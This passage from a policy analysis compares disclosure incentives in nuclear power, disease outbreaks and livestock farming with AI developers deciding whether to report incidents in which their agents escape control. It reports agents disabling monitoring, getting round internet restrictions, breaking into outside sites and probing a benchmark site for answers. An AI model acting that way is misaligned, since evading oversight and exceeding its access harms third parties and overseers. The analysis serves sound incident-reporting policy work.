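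A GE employee who had inspected reactors alongside TEPCO's engineers reported the falsification to the industry ministry in 2000. Regulators could not at first confirm his account, reportedly because TEPCO had destroyed records and repaired the equipment, according to Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal*. He then told them about another case. The Daily Yomiuri, quoted in *TEPCO, Credibility, and the Japanese Crisis*, accused the ministry of conspiring with TEPCO to bury his information. Later press reports said the regulator had also given TEPCO his name. TEPCO began its own investigation in late May 2002, after GE reported the problem, according to TEPCO's *Report on the Investigation into Inspection and Maintenance Problems* (2002).

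The public therefore learned of the falsification more than a decade after it started and two years after the ministry did. The industry minister, Takeo Hiranuma, said "two years is too long", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Cracks in Japan's energy sector*. A company judging its risk one year at a time could easily have thought it was unlikely to be exposed.

The penalty grew as more came out. At first TEPCO was to close five reactors for inspection. In October 2002, about ten employees of TEPCO and its contractor Hitachi admitted rigging tests at the Fukushima No. 1 plant, and regulators planned to suspend the reactor involved for a year, according to The Japan Times' *Tepco reactor faces one-year suspension* (2002). On April 15, 2003, TEPCO shut its last running unit, which left all 17 of its reactors, with a combined capacity of 17,308 megawatts, offline, according to Nuke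 Info Tokyo's *All 17 of TEPCO's units shut down*. The Electricity Forum's *Tokyo Electric Completes All Reactor Shutdowns* puts this at about 30 percent of the company's generating capacity. TEPCO warned of blackouts in Tokyo, according to VOA's *Japan May Face Power Shortage* (2003), and did not restart the last of the 17 reactors until 2005.

TEPCO lost the use of its whole fleet mainly because of the false records, not the cracks. Once regulators couldn't trust the paperwork for one reactor, they had reason to inspect them all. The cover-up therefore hurt TEPCO far more than the cracks alone would have. A similar gap made reporting attractive in the invented figures for AI developers, but TEPCO still didn't report, perhaps because nobody had spelled it out beforehand.

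The scandal led several other utilities to admit hiding cracks. But TEPCO was still disclosing old falsifications nearly four years after the shutdown. In early 2007, after the ministry ordered a review of past data, the company admitted that it had faked a test in 1992, when an emergency cooling pump failed during a government inspection. By then the three-year time limit for punishment had passed, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*, so TEPCO risked less by admitting the falsifications.

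### The control rods at Chernobyl

The RBMK was a Soviet reactor design with a flaw in its emergency shutdown system. Operators slow a reactor by lowering control rods, which absorb neutrons, into the core. In the RBMK, a length of graphite hung beneath most rods, and when a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water lay below the graphite. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so when the descending graphite pushed the water out, the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up. The emergency button took 18 seconds to insert the rods fully, and if operators had raised nearly all of them, it could increase the reactor's power before reducing it.

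Engineers measured this effect in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Chernobyl's Unit 4, which exploded on April 26, 1986. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, reproduces a Soviet commission's account of what happened next. The institute in charge of the reactor's science warned that the effect was extremely dangerous. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about it and said he would change the design, but didn't. He also proposed limiting how many rods operators could fully withdraw, but nobody imposed the limit.

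The Soviet authorities relied on the 14 nearly identical reactors for just over half of the country's nuclear electricity, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Because some regional grids depended heavily on these plants, the designers had rejected the usual rapid shutdown for most emergencies and chosen a controlled reduction in power instead.

Even so, no available evidence shows that anyone hid the rod flaw for fear of losing all 14 reactors. The IAEA group describes a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise, poor communication between plants, and a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production. Similarly, OpenAI's on-call staff decided in June 2026 that an alert about their agents wasn't serious. An earlier accident, at Leningrad in 1975, looks more like concealment. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel, although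 a commission set up afterwards evidently understood that the design was to blame. Operators of other RBMK plants did not learn the real causes.

Reports to the Soviet government after the explosion had identified some of the reactor's design defects by early June 1986. But at a meeting in Vienna that August, the Soviet delegation attributed the accident to an extremely improbable series of operator mistakes and did not mention the rods. Valery Legasov, who led the delegation, said that the designer's only guilt was failing to foresee the operators' "awkward and silly acts". This account was partly true, because the operators had made serious mistakes. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rod effect in 1987. The chairman of the commission that re-examined the accident told Nuclear Engineering International that the design bureau and the scientific institute had refused to give him data from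 the reactor's instruments.

The Soviet Union kept the RBMK family in service even after the Chernobyl accident. It changed the control rods, cut their insertion time to 12 seconds, added neutron absorbers and used more highly enriched fuel. The richer fuel made the plants more expensive to run, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. Chernobyl's three surviving reactors were all running again by the end of 1987. Some of these changes, which engineers had proposed before 1986, would have cost far less than the accident did.

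### Countries that report an outbreak

A country that reports an outbreak can lose more from other countries' reactions than from the disease. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its South American neighbours banned its food products. Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost in health care and lost work, according to *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007).

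Governments sometimes keep disease outbreaks quiet because they fear economic harm. In November 2002, health officials in Guangdong told Beijing about a cluster of unusual pneumonia, later named SARS, but China did not tell the World Health Organization until February 2003. The disease spread to 29 countries and cost the world economy an estimated $30 billion to $100 billion, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*. A field epidemiologist interviewed for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* described a town that avoided officially declaring a cholera outbreak because it feared losing tourists.

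Malani and Laxminarayan modelled the decision as a game. A country chooses how much to spend on looking for disease, and may then find an outbreak. If it reports the outbreak, the WHO decides how much medical help to send, and trading partners decide how much trade to cut off. The outbreak either dies out or becomes an epidemic, which help makes less likely. The country reports when

S ≤ (e₀ − e₁) × Y

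where S is the cost of the trade sanctions, Y is the cost of an epidemic at home, and e₀ and e₁ are the chances of an epidemic without and with help. Suppose an epidemic would cost $10 billion and help would cut its likelihood from 30 percent to 10 percent. Reporting is then worth $2 billion, and the country will report if it expects to lose less than that in trade. Bigger sanctions also make a country spend less on looking, since a discovery is less useful to it.

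The WHO can do little to change a country's decision whether to report an outbreak. It could threaten to withhold help, but nobody would believe it, because once a country reports, the WHO wants to stop the epidemic. Paying for better surveillance helps a country find outbreaks, but the country already has that money when it decides whether to report.

Trading partners sometimes restrict trade with a country they only suspect of having an outbreak, and in the model this can encourage the country to report. If partners in the example have already cut $1.5 billion of trade and would cut a total of $3 billion after a report, reporting costs the country only another $1.5 billion, so it reports. If they had waited, reporting would have cost the full $3 billion, and the country would not have reported.

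More accurate tests, however, can discourage reporting. Trading partners find a positive result more convincing and respond more harshly, and they worry less about a country that reports nothing. The published version, *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011), adds that informal surveillance, such as monitoring rumours, is less likely to discourage disclosure. A country can't control rumours, and they can make its partners wary even if it says nothing.

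The same two researchers and a colleague tested the basic idea on meningitis in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014), using reports to the WHO from 54 African countries. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated and focused on travellers from countries where the disease was common. The vaccine cost $55, more than many pilgrims could afford, so a government that reported cases could make the journey harder for its citizens. From 1996, an international group supplied subsidised vaccine to countries whose reports showed an epidemic.

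The share of countries reporting any cases fell by about 5 percentage points a year under the Saudi rules, then rose by about 6 points a year once countries could get vaccine by reporting. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no similar changes. When the researchers used measles as a control, the fall was smaller and only weakly significant, but the rise held up.

Reporting fell most among countries outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries with a history of large outbreaks. Countries with few past cases could stop reporting without arousing suspicion, but nobody would have believed a belt country that claimed to have no cases. If the drop had come from vaccination preventing outbreaks, reports should have fallen sharply in the belt too. The WHO introduced a standard reporting method at about the same time as the vaccine scheme, which may explain part of the rise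 in reporting. The researchers also caution that a study of this kind can't prove cause.

Worsnop (2019), in *Concealing Disease*, asked whether governments report outbreaks late because they can't detect them or because they don't want to announce them. She analysed how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 and found evidence that both caused delays. Better laboratories alone may therefore not make reporting prompt.

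### What the International Health Regulations promise

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, require a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. In return, other countries should not restrict travel and trade more than the risk requires. A country that goes well beyond the WHO's advice must explain its reasons to the WHO within 48 hours. Governments have sought some version of this bargain since an international conference on cholera in 1851.

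Governments often impose travel or trade barriers during outbreaks against the WHO's recommendation. In *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, Worsnop (2016) describes how 47 states did so during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and argues that governments use barriers to protect their support at home. The 2014 Ebola outbreak was similar, and about a quarter of states imposed barriers in each. In *Provoking Barriers*, Worsnop (2017) points out that the WHO has no power to penalise these states, and that a government considering a report knows other states can't credibly promise not to impose barriers.

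In November 2021, South African scientists identified an unfamiliar variant of the coronavirus, and their government reported it to the WHO on November 24. Two days later the WHO named it Omicron and cautioned against hasty travel restrictions. Within days Britain, the European Union and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa, just as the region's summer tourist season was beginning. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for being good at sequencing viruses. Dutch officials later found the variant in samples taken on November 19 and 23, so it had reached Europe before South Africa reported it.

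Britain removed its travel restrictions in mid-December, and the United States lifted its ban at the end of the year. South Africa kept reporting, and in 2022 its scientists described two more variants, BA.4 and BA.5. South Africa would have gained little by hiding Omicron, because laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong had also sequenced it. A country less likely to be found out might have concluded from the bans that it should stay silent.

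### Farmers who report a sick animal

Farmers can lose healthy animals along with infected ones. During Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, officials confirmed the disease on about 2,000 farms, but the country slaughtered more than six million animals, many of them from neighbouring farms. The government compensated farmers for animals it destroyed to control the disease, but not for the income they lost while they had no livestock. The outbreak probably began on a pig farm, and a court later convicted its owner of failing to report the disease.

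In May 2003, tests showed that one Alberta cow had bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), and dozens of countries closed their markets to Canadian beef. Alberta's premier, Ralph Klein, said that a self-respecting rancher would have "shot, shovelled and shut up". The remark caused outrage, but ranchers did have an incentive to do this, because vets confirm BSE by testing the brain after death, so burying a cow untested would hide the disease. Canada later began paying farmers C$75 for each eligible carcass they offered for testing. Tests rose from several thousand in 2003 to more than 50,000 in 2005, although a government campaign to reopen export markets also contributed to the increase.

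Compensation makes farmers more willing to report disease, but it can also make them less careful, because they lose less if their animals fall ill. Gramig, Horan and Wolf (2009) analysed this problem in *Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard Is Followed by Adverse Selection*. The government can't see how well a farmer protects the herd before an outbreak, or whether the herd is infected afterwards. One payment can't correct both problems, because raising it encourages reporting but discourages prevention.

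Suppose a herd is worth $1 million, and spending $30,000 on prevention cuts the chance of infection from 10 percent to 5 percent. Prevention is worth the money only if an infection would cost the farmer at least $600,000, so compensation can be at most $400,000. But an infected herd that the farmer hides is worth $500,000 on average, because the farmer may be able to sell the animals before anyone notices. The farmer therefore reports only if compensation is at least $500,000, so no single payment can encourage both prevention and reporting.

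A fine for hiding infections can allow compensation to encourage both prevention and reporting. If officials catch half of the farmers who hide an infection and fine them $400,000, hiding is worth only $300,000. Any compensation between $300,000 and $400,000 then makes it worthwhile both to protect the herd and to report an infection. The fine works only if officials have a reasonable chance of discovering the infection, so inspections are still needed.

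Compensation can also encourage early reporting. England compensates poultry farmers only for birds that are healthy when officials cull them because of bird flu, so a farmer who waits to report while the infection spreads gets less. A similar rule for AI would favour a developer that reported a near miss over one that waited for an accident.

### How far the comparison holds for AI developers

An AI developer, like TEPCO or a farmer, usually knows about a fault before outsiders do, and outsiders who learn of it may act against everything that could share it. Aviation regulators did this when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. Malani and Laxminarayan suggest that their model applies to companies deciding whether to look for product defects and report them. A government may be willing to offer lenient treatment, but it can't promise that thousands of customers will be lenient too, just as the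 WHO can't promise how a country's trading partners will respond.

Their result on testing is a warning for AI. If evaluations can one day convincingly show that a fault runs through a whole family, a developer that publishes them could face a harsher response than it would today. Reporting would do less additional harm to a developer if customers were already cautious about every developer that published no incident record. The meningitis data also suggest that a developer with no known incidents can keep quiet more easily than one with known incidents.

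In some of these fields, reporting was worthwhile because it brought help. African governments could get vaccine and farmers can get money, but a developer that reports a control incident mostly faces questions. Outside help in diagnosing the fault might be useful, but for a large model family it seems unlikely to be worth more than the sales at risk.

A shutdown would also have different consequences for an AI company. Most of TEPCO's customers had no other supplier, so it still had them when its reactors restarted, but an AI company's customers could move to a rival within days. Inspectors can measure a crack and check the repair, but nobody can yet check a model's training in the same way, because a model that has learned to hide a behaviour can pass the same tests as one that has lost it. Officials who withdrew a model family would therefore have trouble deciding when to allow it back,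 and a developer would have reason to fear a suspension longer than Fable 5's 18 days.

AI developers can also hide incidents more easily in some ways. TEPCO's repairs required welders, contractors and paint, and a GE employee eventually talked. A developer can retrain a model with a small team and leave no physical trace. Outside firms that run tests, such as Irregular, sometimes see faults, as GE's inspectors did, and an agent that attacks someone else's computers can expose an incident, much as a disease can expose an outbreak by crossing a border. An incident inside a sealed test with no contractor present is easier to hide, like a diseased cow buried on a farm.

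## Can reporting laws and outside detection make concealment fail?

An AI developer deciding whether to report an incident has to consider the fine for hiding it and the chance of being found out. Several governments now require developers to report some incidents, or will from January 2027, but the fines are small compared with the value of a model family. Whether these laws change a developer's decision therefore depends mostly on who else could discover the incident.

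### What the laws require

| Law | In force | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | "Serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
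| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours |
| US securities rule on cyber incidents | December 2023 | Cyber incidents that a public company judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgement |

The EU can impose the largest fines, up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For OpenAI, that would be just under €400 million based on 2025 figures, according to ZDFheute's *Künstliche Intelligenz*. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to a September 2026 CNA explainer. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary EU code of practice that sets specific time limits for "undue delay", such as five days for a serious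 cybersecurity breach.

The securities rule applies to fewer AI incidents than its wording suggests, because it concerns attacks that put a company's own systems or data at risk. When Google's Gemini broke into three other companies, those companies might have had something to tell their investors, but Google probably didn't. The four-day reporting deadline also starts only when the company decides the incident is material. Penalties for misleading investors about hacks have been modest. In 2024, four technology firms paid between $990,000 and $4 million each for playing down their exposure to the SolarWinds attack.

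Apart from these rules, US developers have little obligation to report incidents. CNA reports that no broad federal law makes them disclose dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data, but Fischer and Presta point out that most of the rogue attacks of 2026 exposed no such data.

### Why the breakouts of 2026 fell outside the state laws

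California's law treats an event as a critical safety incident if it is one of the following:

- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, with the same result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
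- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

The Hugging Face break-in, the Medicare breach, the visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police injured nobody, and none cost anywhere near $1 billion. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition, which New York and Illinois have largely copied. California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below their threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

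Of the incident types that California requires developers to report, deception is the most likely to apply to a control incident. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That might count, but only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI is the first to judge whether it did. California exempts these reports from its public records law, so outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI filed one.

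GovAI recommends extending the reporting duty to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would cover most of what happened in 2026, but it would also cover the events that developers can most easily hide, because a near miss in a sealed test has no victim to complain. A wider definition would therefore do little unless governments could also find unreported cases.

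### The EU's inquiry into OpenAI

The EU's definition is broader, but it may not cover the Hugging Face break-in either. Fischer and Presta list its triggers as death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidelines add cybersecurity breaches but aren't binding.

Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that, according to officials on July 31, both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported on October 14 that the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, had judged OpenAI's account insufficient and opened an inquiry that also covers Anthropic. The office asked both companies about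 security, outside evaluations and how they monitor the use of their models.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official answered that the office won't apply the rules to a test itself, but they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. This reading will probably lead to court battles, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

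By mid-October, the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty. According to ZDFheute, such proceedings usually take months or years, and an EU official told the news agency AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States influences enforcement.

OpenAI volunteered a report that it may not have owed, and the AI Office responded with more questions. But the office can also question a company that has reported nothing, so a developer can't count on avoiding questions by staying silent. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29. It can fine a company for a misleading answer and test a model if the answers fall short, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These powers could expose a hidden incident if officials know what to ask about.

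### The White House demand, and what followed

In mid-October 2026, the leaders of President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI policy, warned developers that "delayed notification" of incidents would "not be tolerated". They also warned against inadequate corrective action and failure to take responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force's first case was Anthropic's test model and its 20 visa applications.

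The warning created no legal duty. It built on September's voluntary White House accord, and the task force didn't discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting on October 15. Two days later its chair, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the task force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026). Its recommendations are due in February 2027. One of its vice-chairs is building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

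Even so, a developer could reasonably fear the consequences of ignoring the demand. The government had shown with Fable 5 that it could restrict a model within days. According to CNA, the Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its systems by concealing known dangers. That power makes a false statement risky but doesn't require a company to say anything.

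No federal reporting duty had followed by the end of November. The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on November 5, but none of the six functions that National Law Review lists for it involves requiring developers to report incidents.

California went further, using older laws. On November 16 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Bonk (2026), *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. He also wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI replied that it was being singled out for a problem every major lab has identified.

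Bonta uses OpenAI's candour against it in the complaint, citing its October report about agents disabling their monitoring and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But he also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so silence wouldn't have protected it from criticism. In the earlier formula, lawsuits like this one raise R, the fines and liability that follow a report. If R rose from $0.1 billion to $1 billion, both for developers that report and for those that get caught, the threshold for the $20 billion family would rise from 0.47 to 0.50.

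### Why fines alone do little

Hiding is cheaper when the chance of exposure is below that threshold. The threshold is based on invented figures, including an extra penalty for hiding, F, of $1 billion, most of which would be damage to the company's reputation. If the whole penalty were SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, the family's threshold would be 0.51.

| Penalty for hiding (F) | Threshold, one model worth $1 billion | Threshold, a family worth $20 billion |
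|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| $1 billion | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| $10 billion | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| $49 billion | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Fines matter less as the loss from withdrawal grows, so a law with big fines could get developers to report faults in minor products but barely affect the most important decision, which is whether to report an incident that could force them to withdraw a whole model family.

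A developer that expected a 10 percent chance of exposure would hide a fault in the model family unless the fine, F, reached $49 billion. EU fines are limited to 3 percent of annual revenue, so the EU could impose that much only on a company with revenue above $1.6 trillion a year. The economist Gary Becker observed in 1968 that a state can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more, but this doesn't work when the offender can't pay the necessary fine.

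Raising the chance of exposure is more effective than raising the fine because it makes the developer more likely to face the whole $13 billion cost of a discovered cover-up, including the loss from withdrawal. If a developer's estimate of that chance goes from 35 to 45 percent, the expected cost of hiding rises by $1.3 billion. If the chance stayed at 35 percent, a government would have to raise the fine by about $3.7 billion to get the same result. At 47 percent, reporting becomes cheaper than hiding without any increase in the fine.

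A reporting law can still matter in other ways, by giving a company's lawyers a reason to recommend disclosure and by making silence a violation that an employee can report.

### Victims and outside researchers

Several people outside a developer's control might expose an incident. Suppose a victim, an outside researcher, an auditor and an employee each have an independent 15 percent chance of doing so. Together they have a 48 percent chance, just enough to make reporting cheaper than concealment for the $20 billion family. An incident in a sealed test has no victim, and outside researchers can't see it. The auditor and the employee together then have a 28 percent chance, and F would have to be about $10 billion to make reporting cheaper.

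Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to Hardwareluxx. But most organisations lack its expertise, and a website operator who receives a strange form submission or a burst of requests may take it for spam.

Outside researchers found several incidents that developers had not made public. The four researchers who investigated the German wiki attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Later in September, Transluce found that agents had been using urlquery.net, a public service for checking web addresses, to get around restrictions on their internet access. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) describe attempts to hack three providers of public data, including an Australian government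 website, and link at least some of the activity to OpenAI's agents.

The earliest strong evidence dated from March 6, at least two months before any previously reported incident, but took more than six months to become public. Transluce could find it only because the agents had used services that keep public records, including a Portuguese web archive. Its researchers also found agents probing websites of the White House, several federal departments and five US states, but no sign that the agents had reached anything that wasn't already public.

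### Tracing an agent to its operator

A victim or researcher who finds an intrusion may not know whose agent was responsible. The operator's software can solve this by attaching a digital signature to each request an agent sends, which a website can check against a key the operator has published. Even an unsigned label helps. The tag beginning with "oai" gave Cable and colleagues much firmer evidence in the US Department of Education case than they had in the Canadian archive case, where they declined to name OpenAI.

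When an agent that breaks its limits sends a request through a service like urlquery.net, the request may lose the agent's signature, and the target sees the service's address instead of the agent's. If the operator keeps records, they still show what its agent sent to the service. A rule on attribution would therefore probably have to require operators to search those records when a victim asks.

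Naming the model doesn't necessarily identify who ran it, because many companies can run the same model, and anyone can run one whose weights are public. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a case from October in which agents apparently searched historical newspapers through urlquery. Neither the model nor the operator is known. If nobody can trace an incident to a developer, exposing it puts no pressure on that developer.

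### Testers, auditors and insurers

Government testers can see behaviour before a model reaches the public. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes agents that took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during one of the institute's own cyber tests. The disclosure was embarrassing for the institute because it was running the test. But government testers see only the models that developers provide, and access can fail for other reasons. The EU's cybersecurity agency waited months to test some leading models because of the temporary US export ban, according to ZDFheute.

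Developers can also invite outsiders to investigate, but the developers usually decide what the outsiders may examine. METR (2026) says OpenAI set the period for the Hugging Face review as June 26 to July 13, which is longer than the single week Fortune reported. METR could not examine earlier incidents from training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how OpenAI investigated the incident. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models to run its experiments.

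Developers would find it much harder to steer an auditor who had a legal right to choose what to inspect. GovAI recommends independent investigations of all sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU's rules don't currently require them, even after a developer reports an incident.

Insurers pay for accidents, so they have a financial reason to look for faults. Mark Neely, a consultant and essayist, gives two examples in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (2026). Insurers funded Lloyd's Register to find out which ships were likely to sink, decades before governments regulated shipping, and fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment. An insurer that covered a model family could make access to incident logs a condition of the policy. But it would have little reason to check carefully unless it covered a large share of the potential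 loss.

### Protecting employees who speak up

Employees are often the only people who can expose an incident that happens in a sealed test. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who assess or manage critical safety risks and who warn the authorities or their own managers. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Developers can't use contracts to prevent such warnings, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the EU, whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026.

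Contracts were a serious obstacle to speaking out as recently as 2024, when the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms.

SB 53's whistleblower protection has gaps. It doesn't cover an engineer whose job has nothing to do with critical safety risks, or anyone who goes to a journalist. A narrow definition of reportable incidents also weakens it. An employee who reveals an incident the company didn't have to report can't claim the company broke the reporting law, and would have to show that the danger was catastrophic.

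Better legal protection could reduce the number of people who must know about an incident before reporting it is cheaper than hiding it. For the $20 billion family, that number is 32 if each person has a 2 percent chance of talking, as assumed earlier. If legal protection raised the chance to 5 percent, the number would fall to 13. A company could respond by telling fewer people, but that would make the fault harder to investigate.

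### Protecting researchers who test models

Outside researchers who test a company's products face a different legal risk. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that companies' terms of service discouraged independent safety research. Probing a chatbot for dangerous answers often violates those terms, and the researcher could lose their account or be sued.

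"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that AI companies make two commitments to outside researchers. A company would not sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its rules for disclosing flaws. It also would not suspend their accounts for the research, and an independent party such as a university would help decide who qualified. Hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the idea.

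In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt outside research on AI models from the ban on bypassing digital locks, finding that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from other causes, such as the companies' terms of service. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main hacking law, but it is less clear that this covers someone testing whether a model lies. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for a standard form for reporting flaws and a central body to pass each report to every developer whose models might share the fault. A central body would help with model families, because a researcher rarely knows which products are built on the same base model.

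Legal protection for outside testers would raise the chance of discovery mainly for models already on sale. Nobody outside OpenAI could have tested the internal prototype that broke into Hugging Face. Developers may also have become more wary since June, when a report by Amazon's researchers led to the suspension of Fable 5.

### When both sides publish

A case from October 2026 shows what can happen when two organisations know about the same incident. Trajectory Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, tested whether agents would break rules to complete an impossible task. It asked them to find official answers to maths problems, but no such answers existed. On October 20, about 40 of the agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research group that runs the maths benchmark.

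Epoch noticed the agents' attempted exploits on its website. Trajectory also found them by reading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. The two agreed to continue with a copy of the site, but on October 23 some agents reached the real one again. Epoch later agreed to further tests. In its report, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026), Epoch describes three events and says the agents accessed no private data.

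Both organisations published accounts on the same day in November, though no law required it. Trajectory described its own failures, including a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators get consent before a test, monitor it while it runs and report fully afterwards. Neely thinks each was open because it was certain the other would publish. He concedes that two reports are little evidence and that both organisations could improve their reputations by being candid.

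The formula supports his explanation, because if exposure is certain, hiding only adds F and a higher chance of losing business. But neither organisation had a model family to protect, so they had less to lose by being open than a developer would. Trajectory identified the agents as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch could not independently verify this. Google, the company with a model at stake, had no control over whether the incident became public.

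Irregular had run the tests in which the earlier Gemini break-ins happened, yet the public learned of the break-ins only after The Wall Street Journal asked Google. An outside tester isn't enough if its contract, or its hope of future work, gives it a reason to leave disclosure to the developer. A rule that let evaluators report incidents directly to a regulator, whatever their contracts required, would help remove that reason.

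### Would strict duties make companies record less?

A strict reporting law could make companies more tempted not to look for incidents. SB 53's deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, and the securities rule's when it judges the incident material, so a company that investigates slowly or not at all may never have to report. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen made the general argument in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). If a company must pay for its employees' crimes whatever precautions it took, monitoring employees can increase the number of crimes it pays for, so it may choose to monitor less.

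AI developers may already be missing incidents, even without an incentive to overlook them. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warned in July that labs may lack the monitoring to notice when their models do real harm. Stricter reporting duties could make developers less willing to pay for better monitoring.

Laws could make concealment harder by requiring developers to keep records as well as report incidents. Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires them to track and document serious incidents, and GovAI recommends specifying which data they must preserve. For an agent, this would include its instructions, its written reasoning, the tools it used and the requests it sent. An auditor can spot missing logs much more easily than an unreported incident.

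The invented figures show why this is easier to enforce. In the earlier example, never noticing an incident in the $20 billion family was about $4.3 billion cheaper than reporting one. If such an incident happens once in ten years, the developer saves an average of about $430 million a year by not noticing. An auditor can check the logs every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong, so a yearly fine slightly above that amount would remove the gain. The EU's maximum fine for OpenAI, based on its 2025 figures, is roughly that large.

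A company could still keep the required logs and never read them. Unread logs have some value, though, because Anthropic found its three break-ins by going back through old ones. An auditor could also stage a harmless incident to see whether staff noticed and passed it on. It is harder to stop a company from writing vague conclusions or routing every investigation through its lawyers to keep the findings privileged.

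There is a little evidence that scrutiny can lead to better records. After the Justice Department announced its task force, National Law Review advised companies developing advanced AI to improve how they document incidents and report them to senior staff. Lawyers' public advice is only weak evidence of what companies record in private.

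## How does aviation's non-punitive reporting work, and how far does it carry over?

Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before passing anything to the regulator. This is the best-known example of non-punitive reporting, in which a timely, honest report shields the reporter from some penalties. Later schemes offered airlines similar protection. All of these schemes offer relief from fines and suspensions, but an AI developer has far more to fear from the withdrawal of a model family than from a fine.

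### The crash of TWA Flight 514

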